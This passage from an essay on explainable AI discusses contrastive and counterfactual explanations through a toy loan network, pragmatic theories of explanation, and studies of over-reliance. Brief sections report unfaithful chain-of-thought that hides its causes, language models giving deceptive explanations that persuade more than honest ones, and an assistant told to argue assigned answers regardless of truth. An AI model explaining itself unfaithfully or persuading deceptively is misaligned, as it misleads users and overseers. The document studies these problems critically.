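John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan argued in 2019 that if we accept people's reasons even though they are often unreliable, we may be asking too much of machines. They pointed out that nobody demands an account of a judge's neurons, and that much human decision-making is opaque even to the people who do it. They thought some proposals for explainable AI hold machines to a higher standard than people because their proponents overestimate how transparent people are.

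Zerilli (2022) argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that we could in principle describe a person or a deep neural network in exact physical or mathematical terms, but that the description wouldn't show us how either one reasons. We instead explain people by what they believe and want. Zerilli proposes explaining networks the same way when the aim is to judge whether a decision was justified.

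He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We can apply the laws of physics, rely on what it was designed to do, or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Dennett called the last of these the intentional stance. To predict a chess computer's next move, it is far easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules than to calculate what its circuits will do. The assumption is useful as long as the predictions work, even if the computer has no mind.

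Zerilli argues that an explanation of this form is often enough, provided it also tracks the system's behaviour. For the loan network, we might say that it aims to avoid defaults and treats a debt above 10,000 as ruling out a loan. This explains why the network refused the applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 3, but it wrongly predicts that the network would also refuse someone with an income of 9 and the same debt. We would have to say instead that the network treats such a debt as a serious risk that a high enough income can outweigh.

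The requirement that an explanation track behaviour matters most, because suitable beliefs and goals can make almost any decision sound reasonable. It also means that we shouldn't give a model's own explanation special trust. A chain of thought that leaves out a hint doesn't track the behaviour, since a reader couldn't predict from it that removing the hint would change the answer.

Wang accepts that human reports have the same weaknesses but draws the opposite lesson. Psychologists don't assume that such reports give direct access to causes, so human fallibility is a reason to test models' reports more carefully. Zerilli and Wang are partly addressing different questions. Zerilli asks whether a decision was justified, and allows that some cases need deeper explanations, while Wang asks what science should count as an explanation.

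### Where the comparison breaks down

People and networks also differ in ways that could justify different standards, and one of these is scale. A loan officer's odd habit affects her own customers, and her colleagues have different habits, but a network can apply the same mistake to every application a bank receives. This is a strong reason to test a network more thoroughly than a person, but a weaker reason to demand an explanation of each output, because running the network on thousands of invented applicants may reveal the mistake sooner.

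Another difference is that we share a psychology with the loan officer. Our everyday theories about other people are sometimes wrong, but we developed them by dealing with people, not networks, and they work well enough for most purposes. Haiku's description of carrying the one misleads us because many people add that way, so it sounds convincing. These theories may fit language models better than other networks, since language models learn from human writing, and the agents' aims in the Hugging Face attack were easy enough to understand. But a model can write like a person and still produce its answers in a different way.

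People and networks also differ in accountability. A loan officer who gives false reasons can face questions from her manager and lose her job, so she has a motive to be careful. A network faces no such penalty, so responsibility has to rest with the people who built it or chose to use it. To answer for its decisions, they need some independent evidence that what it wrote about itself is true.

The most important difference is that we can inspect and alter a network's internals. Smith and Miller objected that no participant in the application study could compare the two versions, and no experimenter can make the same person read an application for the first time twice. With a network, we can rerun the same case with one detail changed and any random draws held fixed, or overwrite a single activation. The double-standard argument is a persuasive reason not to reject a network for being as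 opaque as a judge, but a much less persuasive reason to leave a network's account of itself unchecked when we have the means to check it.

Researchers have begun to automate such checks. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) compare each sentence of a chain of thought with a small traced circuit. To save time, they trace only tokens that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement would change what follows. They build one graph from the circuits and another from the model's representations of the sentences, and treat a large difference between the graphs as a sign of unfaithfulness. They report that their method outperformed earlier detectors on four datasets. However, the datasets' labels are based on observable signs of unfaithfulness, not on known causes, and the circuits come from a replacement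 model with errors of its own. A large difference is therefore a reason to investigate a chain of thought, for example by changing a suspected cause and running the model again.

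## What does a contrastive explanation add or leave out?

When researchers change a suspected cause and rerun a model, they compare the output with one that might have occurred instead. Several philosophers have argued since about 1980 that every request for an explanation contains a comparison like this, even if the person asking doesn't mention it. On their view, "why P?" is short for "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil, the alternative that did not happen. A contrastive explanation answers the longer question.

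### Facts and foils

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated contrastive explanation with the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied that banks were where the money was. This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anyone at all. As Miller (2021) recounts in *Contrastive explanation*, Garfinkel concluded that we only ever explain an event together with a definite range of alternatives.

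Bas van Fraassen treats the alternatives as part of the question. A why-question has a topic, P, and a contrast class, X, and the person asking it assumes that P is true and every other member of X is false. An answer must be true and relevant to why P came about instead of the others. Two people can therefore ask different questions with the same words if they have different contrast classes in mind.

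According to Peter Lipton's (1990) difference condition, explaining why P happened rather than Q requires naming "a causal difference between P and not-Q". This difference consists of a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the history ...". Suppose a barn burned down after someone dropped a cigarette in the hay, while the barn next door did not. Oxygen was a cause of the fire, but there was oxygen next door too. Nobody dropped a cigarette there, so the cigarette explains why this barn burned rather than its neighbour.

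We can similarly ask why the network refused the loan applicant, who has an income of 4 and a debt of 3, but approved someone else.

| Approved applicant | Income | Debt | Score | Difference from the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3 | She owes 3 instead of 1 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 2 | She earns 4 instead of 9 |

Her debt explains the refusal when she is compared with A, and her income explains it when she is compared with B. Both explanations are true, because the network would have approved her with A's debt or with B's income. Her income and debt were both causes of the refusal, and which one the explanation mentions depends on the comparison. Her Shapley values changed with the baseline for much the same reason.

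Comparing her with both A and B gives a third answer. Germund Hesslow, who developed a similar account in the 1980s, counted something as the cause only if it would have had the same effect on everyone in the comparison group. A debt of 3 fails this test because B has the same debt and got the loan, and an income of 4 fails because A has that income and also got the loan. Only the combination passes, so a bank that compares her with all its approved applicants may have to cite everything on the form.

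### Miller's structural model

Miller translates the difference condition into structural causal models, the systems of equations that Pearl introduced. He distinguishes counterfactual questions, which ask why P happened in one case rather than a Q that never happened, from bi-factual questions, which ask why P happened in one case but Q in another. The comparisons with A and B are bi-factual, as is the question of why an updated model gives a different output from the old one. Miller knew of no work in AI on bi-factual questions, although some intensive-care clinicians in a study he cites had wanted to see past patients with similar signs but possibly different diagnoses.

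His definition builds on Joseph Halpern's account of an actual cause. A set of variables with their actual values is an actual cause of an event if three things hold:

- The variables have those values and the event occurs.
- Some other values for those variables would have prevented the event, perhaps with certain other variables held where they were.
- No smaller part of the set would meet both conditions.

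The refused applicant's debt and income are actual causes of the refusal. So is the value of h1, because the network would approve her if h1 were 6. The value of h2 is not an actual cause, because the network would refuse her even if h2 were 0.

For a counterfactual question, "why φ rather than ψ?", a contrastive cause is a pair of settings of the same variables, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. Miller sets five conditions, in which a partial cause is any part of an actual cause:

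1. X = x is a partial cause of φ in the actual case.
2. ψ is false in the actual case.
3. We can set some variables so that X = y becomes a partial cause of ψ.
4. The two settings have nothing in common.
5. No larger set of variables meets the first four conditions.

Let φ be the refusal and ψ an approval. The pair ⟨debt = 3, debt = 1⟩ satisfies the definition because the debt of 3 caused the refusal, the network did not approve the applicant, and if we set her debt to 1, that debt causes an approval. We can't add income to the pair because her debt is already an actual cause by itself, so adding income would break the rule against unnecessary parts. But ⟨income = 4, income = 9⟩ and ⟨h1 = 1, h1 = 6⟩ also satisfy the definition. The definition specifies exactly what counts as an answer, but several answers qualify, including one about h1, a part of the network that the applicant has never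 heard of.

### The nearest approval

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made the best-known practical proposal in 2017. They suggested that organisations give people counterfactual explanations, which state a change to the input that would have changed the output. Their hope was that people could understand and contest a decision this way without the organisation having to open up its model. To find a small change, software solves an optimisation problem:

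minimise over x′, for ever larger λ: λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the altered one, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, y′ is the output the person wanted, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises any x′ whose output differs from y′. Raising λ increases this penalty until the software has to find an x′ that produces y′, and can only reduce the distance between x and x′.

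For the loan network, f is the score and y′ is 2, the lowest score that gets approval. Where both h1 and h2 are active, the score is income − 3·debt + 2, so it equals 2 when the income is exactly three times the debt. If the applicant's income stays at 4, her debt must fall to 4/3, or about 13,300. If her debt stays at 3, her income must rise to 9. These are both correct counterfactual explanations, and which one the software returns depends on d:

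| Measure of distance | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two changes | 4 | 4/3 |
| Sum of the two changes, with the change in income divided by 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Straight-line distance | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Wachter and colleagues recommended dividing each change by how much that input varies from person to person. Incomes could easily vary four times as much as debts, so dividing by 4 is reasonable. The three measures lead to three different pieces of advice for the same applicant about the same decision.

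A contrastive explanation differs slightly from a counterfactual one. Miller imagines a program that identifies insects and spiders from a table of their features. If we ask why it classified something as a bee rather than a fly, "because it has four wings instead of two" is a good contrastive answer, and someone could give it without knowing anything else about the animal. But in the table, bees also have stingers and flies don't. If we changed only the wings, the program would output "unknown", so a counterfactual explanation has to include the stinger as well. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) note in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that the distinction is less clear when there are only two possible outputs.

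### Does the contrast add anything?

Some philosophers doubted that contrastive questions need a theory of their own. David-Hillel Ruben treated a contrastive explanation as a conjunction of the histories of the two events. Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" means "why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about a conjunction.

Lipton replied that the combined fact is harder to explain. We would need to give the full causes of both outcomes, including the oxygen, to explain why one barn burned and the other did not, but we need only the cigarette to explain why the first burned rather than the other. Someone who knows only how many wings the insect has can answer the contrastive question but not Temple's version of it.

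Lipton seems right about what people want to hear, but Temple has a point when there are only two outputs. Being refused is the same as not being approved, so "why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" means the same as "why did you refuse me?" In such cases the contrast becomes informative only when someone picks a particular approved applicant, or a particular change, to compare with. The contrast also adds no causes, since on the interventionist view everything a contrastive explanation cites was already a cause of the output. It helps by leaving out the other causes.

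### Too many answers

Larger models can have far more than three counterfactuals for one output. Canizales and colleagues took pictures that a vision model had correctly identified as cars and searched for minimal sets of concepts whose erasure changed the answer. The average number of sets found per picture ranged from 3.0 to 1,601.7, depending on the search method and on how they erased a concept. Some of the low averages reflect searches that stopped early.

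When an output has many contrastive explanations, one way to choose among them is to look for those that recur across many pictures, and short ones recur most. This makes sense for an engineer who wants to know why a model keeps mistaking trucks for cars. It is less suitable for an individual applicant, because the change that would help most people may be one she can't make.

Somebody has to choose which change to report for a single decision. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, notes that a counterfactual explanation correctly identifies the smallest change under the chosen distance function, and that developers can publish this function. Publishing it would let an outsider check the bank's calculation, but wouldn't show that the function suits the applicant. A bank that didn't want to reveal its double penalty for debt could choose a function under which the smallest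 change was usually to income, and every explanation would still be true. Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several different counterfactuals, which would make this concealment harder, although the bank would still decide which ones to include.

### A change on the form and a change in the world

A counterfactual explanation describes what the network would do with a different input, but the person affected may not be able to make that change. Many models use a person's age, for example, and "you would have got the loan if you were ten years older" may be true but is useless to the applicant as advice.

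Even a change she can make may cause other changes. Suppose she sells her car to cut her debt to 4/3, but without the car she has to take a job closer to home, and her income falls from 4 to 3. Her score is then 5/3 − 2/3 = 1, and the network refuses her again. The explanation was correct, because it described a change in debt with income held fixed, but she could not lower her debt without also lowering her income. To predict the effect of selling the car, the bank would need a causal model of her life as well as of its network. It would also have to still be using the same network when she reapplied.

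Miller also distinguishes what causes a model's output from what causes the thing it predicts. The number of legs causes his program to output "spider", but an animal's genes make it a spider. Similarly, an applicant who moves her debt to an account the form doesn't ask about would change the network's output without becoming more likely to repay. The counterfactual can still be a true explanation of the refusal, but explaining an output is a different task from advising a person.

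### Guessing what the user expected

People often leave the foil unstated, as Sutton's journalist did. Software usually uses the output closest to the actual one as the foil, or asks the user for one. Buçinca and colleagues object that the model's closest output may not be one that anyone had in mind. They instead trained a second model to predict what people would choose, and tested whether contrasts with the predicted choice helped people learn.

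Their participants read descriptions of fictional people and picked the best of seven exercises for each. They did five of these tasks alone, then 14 with one of five kinds of support, then another five alone. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right 71.4% of the time. People working alone in earlier trials were right about 30% of the time. One of the fictional people, Natalie, is 62, isn't very active, enjoys indoor group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants given the contrastive explanation read that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that Pilates was better because it does more for flexibility. The ordinary, one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of Pilates.

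The researchers analysed the results of 628 people. The table gives the share of correct answers in the last five tasks, adjusted for performance in the first five:

| Support during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.39 |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 0.41 |
| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 0.43 |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 0.47 |

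People who had seen contrasts with the predicted choice did significantly better than those who had seen one-sided explanations (p = 0.02), and their decisions during the 14 tasks were no less accurate. The gain was less than half a question out of five. Their advantage over people who had seen a random foil was only marginally significant, so it is less certain that choosing the foil well matters. Participants who were asked for their own choice first did not do significantly better than those who had seen one-sided explanations, possibly because they got a one-sided explanation whenever they agreed with the AI. They also felt less competent and less independent than those who saw a predicted foil.

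The comparison with no support is weaker than it looks, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% only from the groups that worked with the AI. This doesn't affect the comparison between kinds of explanation. A more important limit is that the explanations taught people about exercise. The simulated AI was a scoring formula with planted mistakes, and GPT-4 described the differences between two exercises and added general knowledge. The experiment is therefore good evidence that contrasts can help people learn a task, at least for a few minutes, but it did not test whether contrasts help people understand a network.

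There is some evidence that contrasts also make people more careful. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study of fact-checking in which a language model gave reasons why a claim might be true and why it might be false. People who saw both kinds of reasons relied less on the model when it was wrong.

### Contrasts inside the network

Like other explanations based only on the inputs, a counterfactual doesn't describe the mechanism. A different network, whose only rule is to approve anyone with an income at least three times their debt, would give the refused applicant the same counterfactuals, a debt of 4/3 or an income of 9, although it has no h1 or h2. This limit comes from looking only at inputs rather than from contrast itself, since Miller's definition also applies to h1. Researchers have recently derived contrasts from internal structure in at least two ways.

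Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, ask why a language model wrote a wrong token rather than a right one. They take the two tokens' scores from just before the model converts its scores into probabilities, and subtract the right token's score from the wrong token's. Anything in the model that raises both scores equally cancels out. They then work backwards from the difference, layer by layer, and divide it among the internal states and input tokens that contributed to it.

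In one case, a model with 0.6 billion weights was asked to write a travel plan in the style of Shakespeare without any commas. It wrote a comma where "and" would have been correct. The word "commas" in the instructions should have counted against the comma, but it hardly did in this model, though it clearly did in one with 4 billion weights. Tan and colleagues also checked their attributions by intervening on the input. Masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to make the model drop the wrong token.

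Finding a foil was difficult. Tan and colleagues looked for the earliest token at which an answer went wrong. Four language models proposed candidates, which people then checked. Substituting the foil for the wrong token had to put the answer back on a correct course, and the model had to prefer the wrong token by a factor of at least 2.7. Only 17.0% to 40.7% of the failures met these conditions, depending on the benchmark. The rest may include many answers that went wrong gradually, for which it doesn't make sense to ask why the model chose one token rather than another.

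Even with a clean foil, some failures remained unexplained. On three of the four benchmarks, the scores of the input tokens alone usually showed what had gone wrong. In mathematics, a substantial fraction of failures made no sense even after the researchers traced the internal states. For example, a model working out 1.0175²⁰ correctly wrote "1.4" and then ranked 0 above 1 as the next digit. The researchers suspect that they would have to trace individual neurons to find out why.

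*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* gives exact answers to "why not?" questions, but for much simpler networks. Inputs that activate exactly the same units form a region, and within a region the network is a linear formula. The method checks whether the foil is possible anywhere in the region that contains the actual input.

The refused applicant is in the region where the formula is income − 3·debt + 2. Other applicants in this region, including B, do get loans, so the foil is possible there. The explanation is then the condition that separates the two outputs. The network refused her because her income was less than three times her debt. This explanation covers both of her counterfactuals and every combination between them, and it requires no distance function.

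If the foil isn't possible in the region, the method switches units on or off, one at a time at first, until it finds a region where the foil is possible. For an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 3, h1 is inactive, and nobody with an inactive h1 can get a loan. Switching h1 on leads to the region where B got approval, so the explanation is that her income doesn't exceed her debt. This is true but easy to misread. If her income rose to 3.5, it would exceed her debt, but she still wouldn't get the loan, because she needs an income of 9. The explanation identifies the border of the nearest region that contains an approval, and she may have to go well beyond that border to get one.

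In the worst case, the search must check every pattern, and a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ. According to the paper, most searches should end much sooner. Reading the results may be a harder problem, because each condition can involve every input. With two inputs, a condition is a rule that a loan officer could remember, but with several hundred it is a long equation. The method has not yet been tried on users.

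## Should the listener's needs decide what counts as a good explanation?

An explanation of why a network refused someone a loan can be exact and still be useless to her if it states a condition involving several hundred inputs. By a social standard, such an explanation is poor because explanations are meant to help the person who asked. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts non-pragmatic theories, which define an explanation as the correct answer to a question, whether or not the listener can follow it, with pragmatic theories, which define it as a good answer for someone to give to a particular audience.

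### How people explain things to each other

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications to find out what people expect from an explanation. He argues that AI researchers mostly rely on their own intuitions about this, although the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson.

Miller also stresses that people rarely want to know all the causes of an event. They select one or two, often because these were unusual or intentional. For example, a faulty seal seems a better explanation of the Challenger space shuttle disaster than oxygen in the atmosphere. Oxygen was the more certain cause, but everyone already knows that the atmosphere contains it.

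People also prefer causes to probabilities. If a student asks why she got 50% in an exam, hearing that most students got about 50% won't satisfy her. Explaining why most students did badly would be better, and explaining what she got wrong would be better still.

Finally, people fit explanations to what they think the listener knows. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight. They then explained the assault to a person who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. The participants tended to mention whatever they thought that person didn't know.

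### Rules of conversation as criteria

The psychologist Denis Hilton built a theory on findings like these. He separates diagnosis, in which someone works out the causes, from presentation, in which they tell somebody else. Presentation is a kind of conversation, so Hilton holds that it should follow the four maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative conversation. We can apply them to the bank's letter to the refused applicant:

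| Maxim | What it asks of a speaker | A letter that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | "Your employment history is too short" |
| Quantity | Say as much as the listener needs and no more | A record of every calculation the network made |
| Relation | Be relevant | "We refused many applicants this month" |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | "h2 was 2" |

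Only the first letter says anything false. The other three could be perfectly faithful to the network and still fail as explanations.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl formalized part of this idea. They represent what a listener knows as the set of situations she considers possible. An explanation supplies facts that rule out some of these situations until the cause of the event is clear. Suppose a loan officer knows the network's equations and the applicant's income of 4, but not her debt. From the refusal, the officer can work out only that the debt is more than 4/3. Telling the officer that it is 3 completes the explanation. The applicant already knows what she owes, so telling her rules out nothing. She needs to know how the network treats debts above 10,000.

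An explanation can do harm by including too much. In a study by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people predicted a student's grades from how many hours a week he studied. Adding irrelevant details about him made their predictions less extreme, apparently because they assumed that anything a speaker mentions must matter. In a follow-up study, the effect disappeared when people were told that the details had been chosen at random. A bank that lists 20 attributions could similarly distract an applicant from the two factors that decided her case.

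But selecting only a few causes isn't always best. Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in how correct and how complete they were. People understood the recommender best when the explanations were both correct and complete, although these took more effort to use. People least liked explanations that were correct but incomplete, and asked for more clarification. The right amount of detail seems to depend on whether someone wants to understand one recommendation or learn how the system works.

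### Models of a model

In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) argue that most explainable-AI methods don't produce explanations in this everyday sense. Most of them approximate a complex model with a simpler one, much as scientists use simplified models to describe physical systems. Newtonian physics is accurate enough for most engineering, but GPS would be too inaccurate without general relativity. An engineer who knows where an approximation fails can use it safely, but a layperson may mistake it for the truth.

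The loan formula, income − 3·debt + 2, is such an approximation. It lets an expert answer many what-if questions within its range, so Mittelstadt and colleagues compare models like this to a do-it-yourself kit for explanations. They would rather give people affected by a decision a finished explanation that is contrastive, selective and open to further questions. They admit that a single contrast may not be the one the person cares about.

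Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, agrees that these methods resemble scientific models but thinks that is a good thing. Philosophers traditionally require an explanation to be true. Páez holds that no one can meet this requirement for an opaque network, because its successes and failures can't be traced to particular causal paths inside it. He therefore proposes that researchers aim for understanding, which is possible despite some falsehood. For example, a subway map distorts distances, but passengers understand the subway better with it than with an accurate plan.

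Páez holds that understanding includes being able to say what would happen in other circumstances. Suppose the bank tells the applicant only that her debt was too high. She knows a cause of the refusal, but she can't tell whether paying off half the debt would change the decision. It wouldn't, because with a debt of 1.5 her score would be 1.5, below the 2 she needs. To answer such questions, people need some grasp of the model as a whole, even if it comes from a simplified version.

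Páez still says that a simplified model must be as faithful as possible to the original and completely open about its limits. But his reason for dropping the truth requirement looks weaker than it did in 2020. Researchers have since confirmed a causal path for a particular output by replacing Claude's Texas features with California ones. Such results cover only some outputs and part of each mechanism, so they don't refute him in general, but they show that true causal claims about a network's insides are possible in principle.

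### One refusal, three listeners

Nyrup and Robinson (2022) give the most developed version of this approach in *Explanatory pragmatism*. They say that a system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the conclusions its purposes require. We therefore have to ask who the audience is, why it needs an explanation, which conclusions it must be able to draw, and what information would let it do so. Nyrup and Robinson hold that it makes no sense to call a system more or less explainable until someone answers these questions.

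Three people might ask about the same refusal:

| Listener | Question | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | What would have got me the loan? | A debt of about 13,300 or less, with the same income |
| Auditor | Is the heavy penalty for debt justified? | How often past borrowers with debts above and below 10,000 failed to repay |
| Engineer | Would a smaller penalty have changed this decision? | No, because even without the penalty the score would be only 1 |

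The answers are compatible, but none would satisfy the other two listeners. The auditor's answer comes from the bank's records rather than the network, so even a complete account of the mechanism would not answer the auditor's question.

Professionals who rely on a system often have questions more like the auditor's. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting Explainable AI in Context*, argue that doctors need an "institutional explanation", which says why a system is reliable, suited to its task and adjusted to where they use it. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Clinicians there wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had checked it, and which decisions it was meant to support. They didn't want to know what had caused the sepsis, because the cause wouldn't change the treatment.

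Nyrup and Robinson's standard depends on what a listener needs to be able to do, which can differ from what she wants. An applicant may want only reassurance, while a regulator insists that she should be able to spot a mistake in her file. If they disagree about whether the bank's letter explained anything, then on this account they are disagreeing about what applicants should be able to do, and they should argue about that directly. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (2026), a successor paper by Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, keeps the idea that explaining is an activity with a goal and draws on research into AI literacy, or what people need to know about AI to use it well.

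### Satisfied by a falsehood

An explanation can meet a listener's needs and still be false. Nyrup and Robinson consider an AI system that predicts that a patient won't wake from a coma. Suppose the patient's relatives believe in astrology, and the explanation only has to help them tell a coherent story about the illness. An account of the position of the stars would then count as a good explanation.

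Nyrup and Robinson accept this result but consider it harmless, because coherence is rarely the only purpose and an astrological story fails if anyone also wants accuracy. Giving relatives only a coherent story would usually be paternalistic and perhaps manipulative, and Nyrup and Robinson think this ethical objection is stronger than a complaint about the meaning of "explanation". Their reply works if someone in the conversation insists on accuracy, but the bank's applicant may not know that she needs to.

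People often seem to accept an uninformative reason when little is at stake. In a well-known 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to cut in line at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 94% if told the person was in a rush, and 93% if told only "because I have to make copies". With 20 pages, the uninformative reason worked no better than none (24% agreed in both cases), while being in a rush raised agreement to 42%.

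Malin Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with software in 2019. Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutritional advice, and those who received explanations without any content reported about as much trust as those who received real ones. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a difference.

Believing that an AI is helping can change people's expectations. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which 369 and 100 people solved word puzzles. Some believed that an AI was adapting the task to them, though no one received AI support. They expected to do better, and still held that expectation after finishing. This is a reason to distrust studies that judge a system by how users feel about it, though the experiments didn't test explanations.

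Some researchers nevertheless treat trust as a measure of quality. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) showed 750 people a video of a simulated chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a less familiar disease. The chatbot explained its diagnosis with a list of influential symptoms, a counterfactual, or a reference to other people's cases, or it gave no explanation. The type of explanation made no significant difference to trust for migraine (p = 0.65) and only a marginally significant difference for temporal arteritis (p = 0.09). Trust depended more clearly on the disease, which supports Miller's point that explanations matter most to people who lack knowledge.

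The study couldn't show whether anyone trusted the chatbot for a good reason, because it didn't compare trust with accuracy. Woodcock and colleagues also point out that the company wants patients to follow the app's advice, while a patient wants to know what is causing her symptoms. If the company uses trust to choose between explanations, it will choose the one that best serves its own goal. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn of the same conflict of interest, in which an organisation picks an acceptable-sounding reason to discourage people from contesting a decision.

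### Do explanations help people spot mistakes?

A better test of an explanation is whether people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports that accepting wrong answers, called over-reliance, is the most common problem in experiments on how people make decisions with AI.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues ran an influential experiment of this kind in 2021. People judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law-school entrance test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further and made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), also found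 that explanations did not significantly improve joint performance.

Over-reliance isn't inevitable, however. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes five studies by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, who see over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. As this predicts, explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy to understand, and people used them more when good performance paid better.

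This could explain much of the conflict between the results. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, where a person can follow a suggested path and see whether it hits a wall. Highlighted words in a review don't make the verdict as easy to check. A counterfactual for a loan is even harder to check, because only the bank can run the network.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested ways of doing this with 199 people, such as asking them to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, which is a problem for judging an explanation by how well it satisfies its listener.

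### Misleading explanations from language models

Language models can write a fluent case for almost any answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures how often this misleads people:

false trust = (wrong answers judged correct) / (all answers judged correct)

If someone accepts 40 answers and 10 of them are wrong, their false trust is 25%. Someone who accepts everything has false trust equal to the AI's error rate. The measure doesn't penalise people for rejecting correct answers, so a very suspicious person could score well while learning little from the AI.

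Participants had a stake in judging the answers correctly. They accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was very high when the explanation gave only reasons for the answer, and lowest when it gave both the answer's merits and its faults. This fits the fact-checking study in which people who saw reasons on both sides relied less on a model when it was wrong.

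A deliberately false explanation can be more persuasive than an honest one. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues in which language models' deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies in which participants talked to a model that argued for a conspiracy theory. Those participants all had to complete a corrective debriefing before leaving.

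These studies concern people's beliefs about the world rather than about a network, but they involve the skills that the social standard rewards. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers instructed an AI assistant to persuade people of an assigned answer, whether or not it was correct. The assistant had to respond directly to each person's concerns, keep its messages to about 300 characters and sound conversational. Those instructions closely match Grice's maxims of relation, quantity and manner, but leave out his fourth maxim, quality, which requires truthfulness.

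### Choosing among true causes

Defenders of the social standard can reply that it was never meant to replace truth. In Hilton's theory, the explainer diagnoses the causes before presenting them, so the listener's needs determine only which of the known causes to mention. Miller likewise says that truth is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient. On this reading, "your employment history is too short" fails at the diagnosis stage, however well it suits the applicant.

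This reply seems right for the loan network. The bank can find out what would have changed the decision and then choose the facts that would help the applicant most. That choice can still mislead, for example if the bank mentions only her income to hide the penalty for debt. But that is a reason to look harder at what she needs. If she needs to know about the penalty, an explanation that omits it is not a good one.

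Miller's own wording is looser than the reply suggests. In a footnote, he says a fact meets the truth condition if it is true or the listener considers it likely. He also proposes that when the goal is to build trust, a system could give simplicity, generality and agreement with the listener's beliefs at least as much weight as likelihood. An applicant who believes that banks care about employment history would find the false letter both simple and likely.

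### When nobody knows the causes

The reply also depends on a completed diagnosis, which researchers often can't produce for a large language model. *Explainable AI in healthcare* argues that many people want causal explanations from medical AI, but the available methods often can't provide them and work better as descriptions.

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose "Explanatory AI", which would answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?" They developed the idea partly from interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. If such a system recommended a change of dose, it would explain the change to a nurse in terms of the patient's condition and normal medical practice, rather than list attributions such as +0.12 for age. Where appropriate, it would put plausibility in context ahead of algorithmic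 detail.

This could help a nurse judge whether the dose is sensible. But the system may have recommended it for another reason, such as a quirk in one hospital's records, and the medical account would sound the same. It would then justify the dose without explaining the output. Meske and colleagues intend their approach to complement existing methods, and say that keeping such accounts faithful is still an unsolved problem. Their paper offers design principles and sample screens, but no test of whether the accounts match the model.

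We can't rely on listeners to tell a satisfying explanation from a correct one. Tania Lombrozo gave people a choice between one disease that explained all of a patient's symptoms and several diseases that together did. Even when she told them how common each disease was, they preferred the combination only when it was much more likely than the single disease. A preference for simple explanations can't reveal unknown causes, and it may lead listeners to choose the wrong explanation.

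Grice's maxim of quality gives better guidance here, because it also forbids claims made without enough evidence. A bank that can't explain its model's internal workings can still rerun the model with a smaller debt and report that the application would have been approved. But the rerun doesn't show that the model treats large debts as a sign of recklessness, so the bank shouldn't say that it does, even if every applicant would find that explanation easier to accept.

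## Should an explanation be judged as an argument open to challenge?

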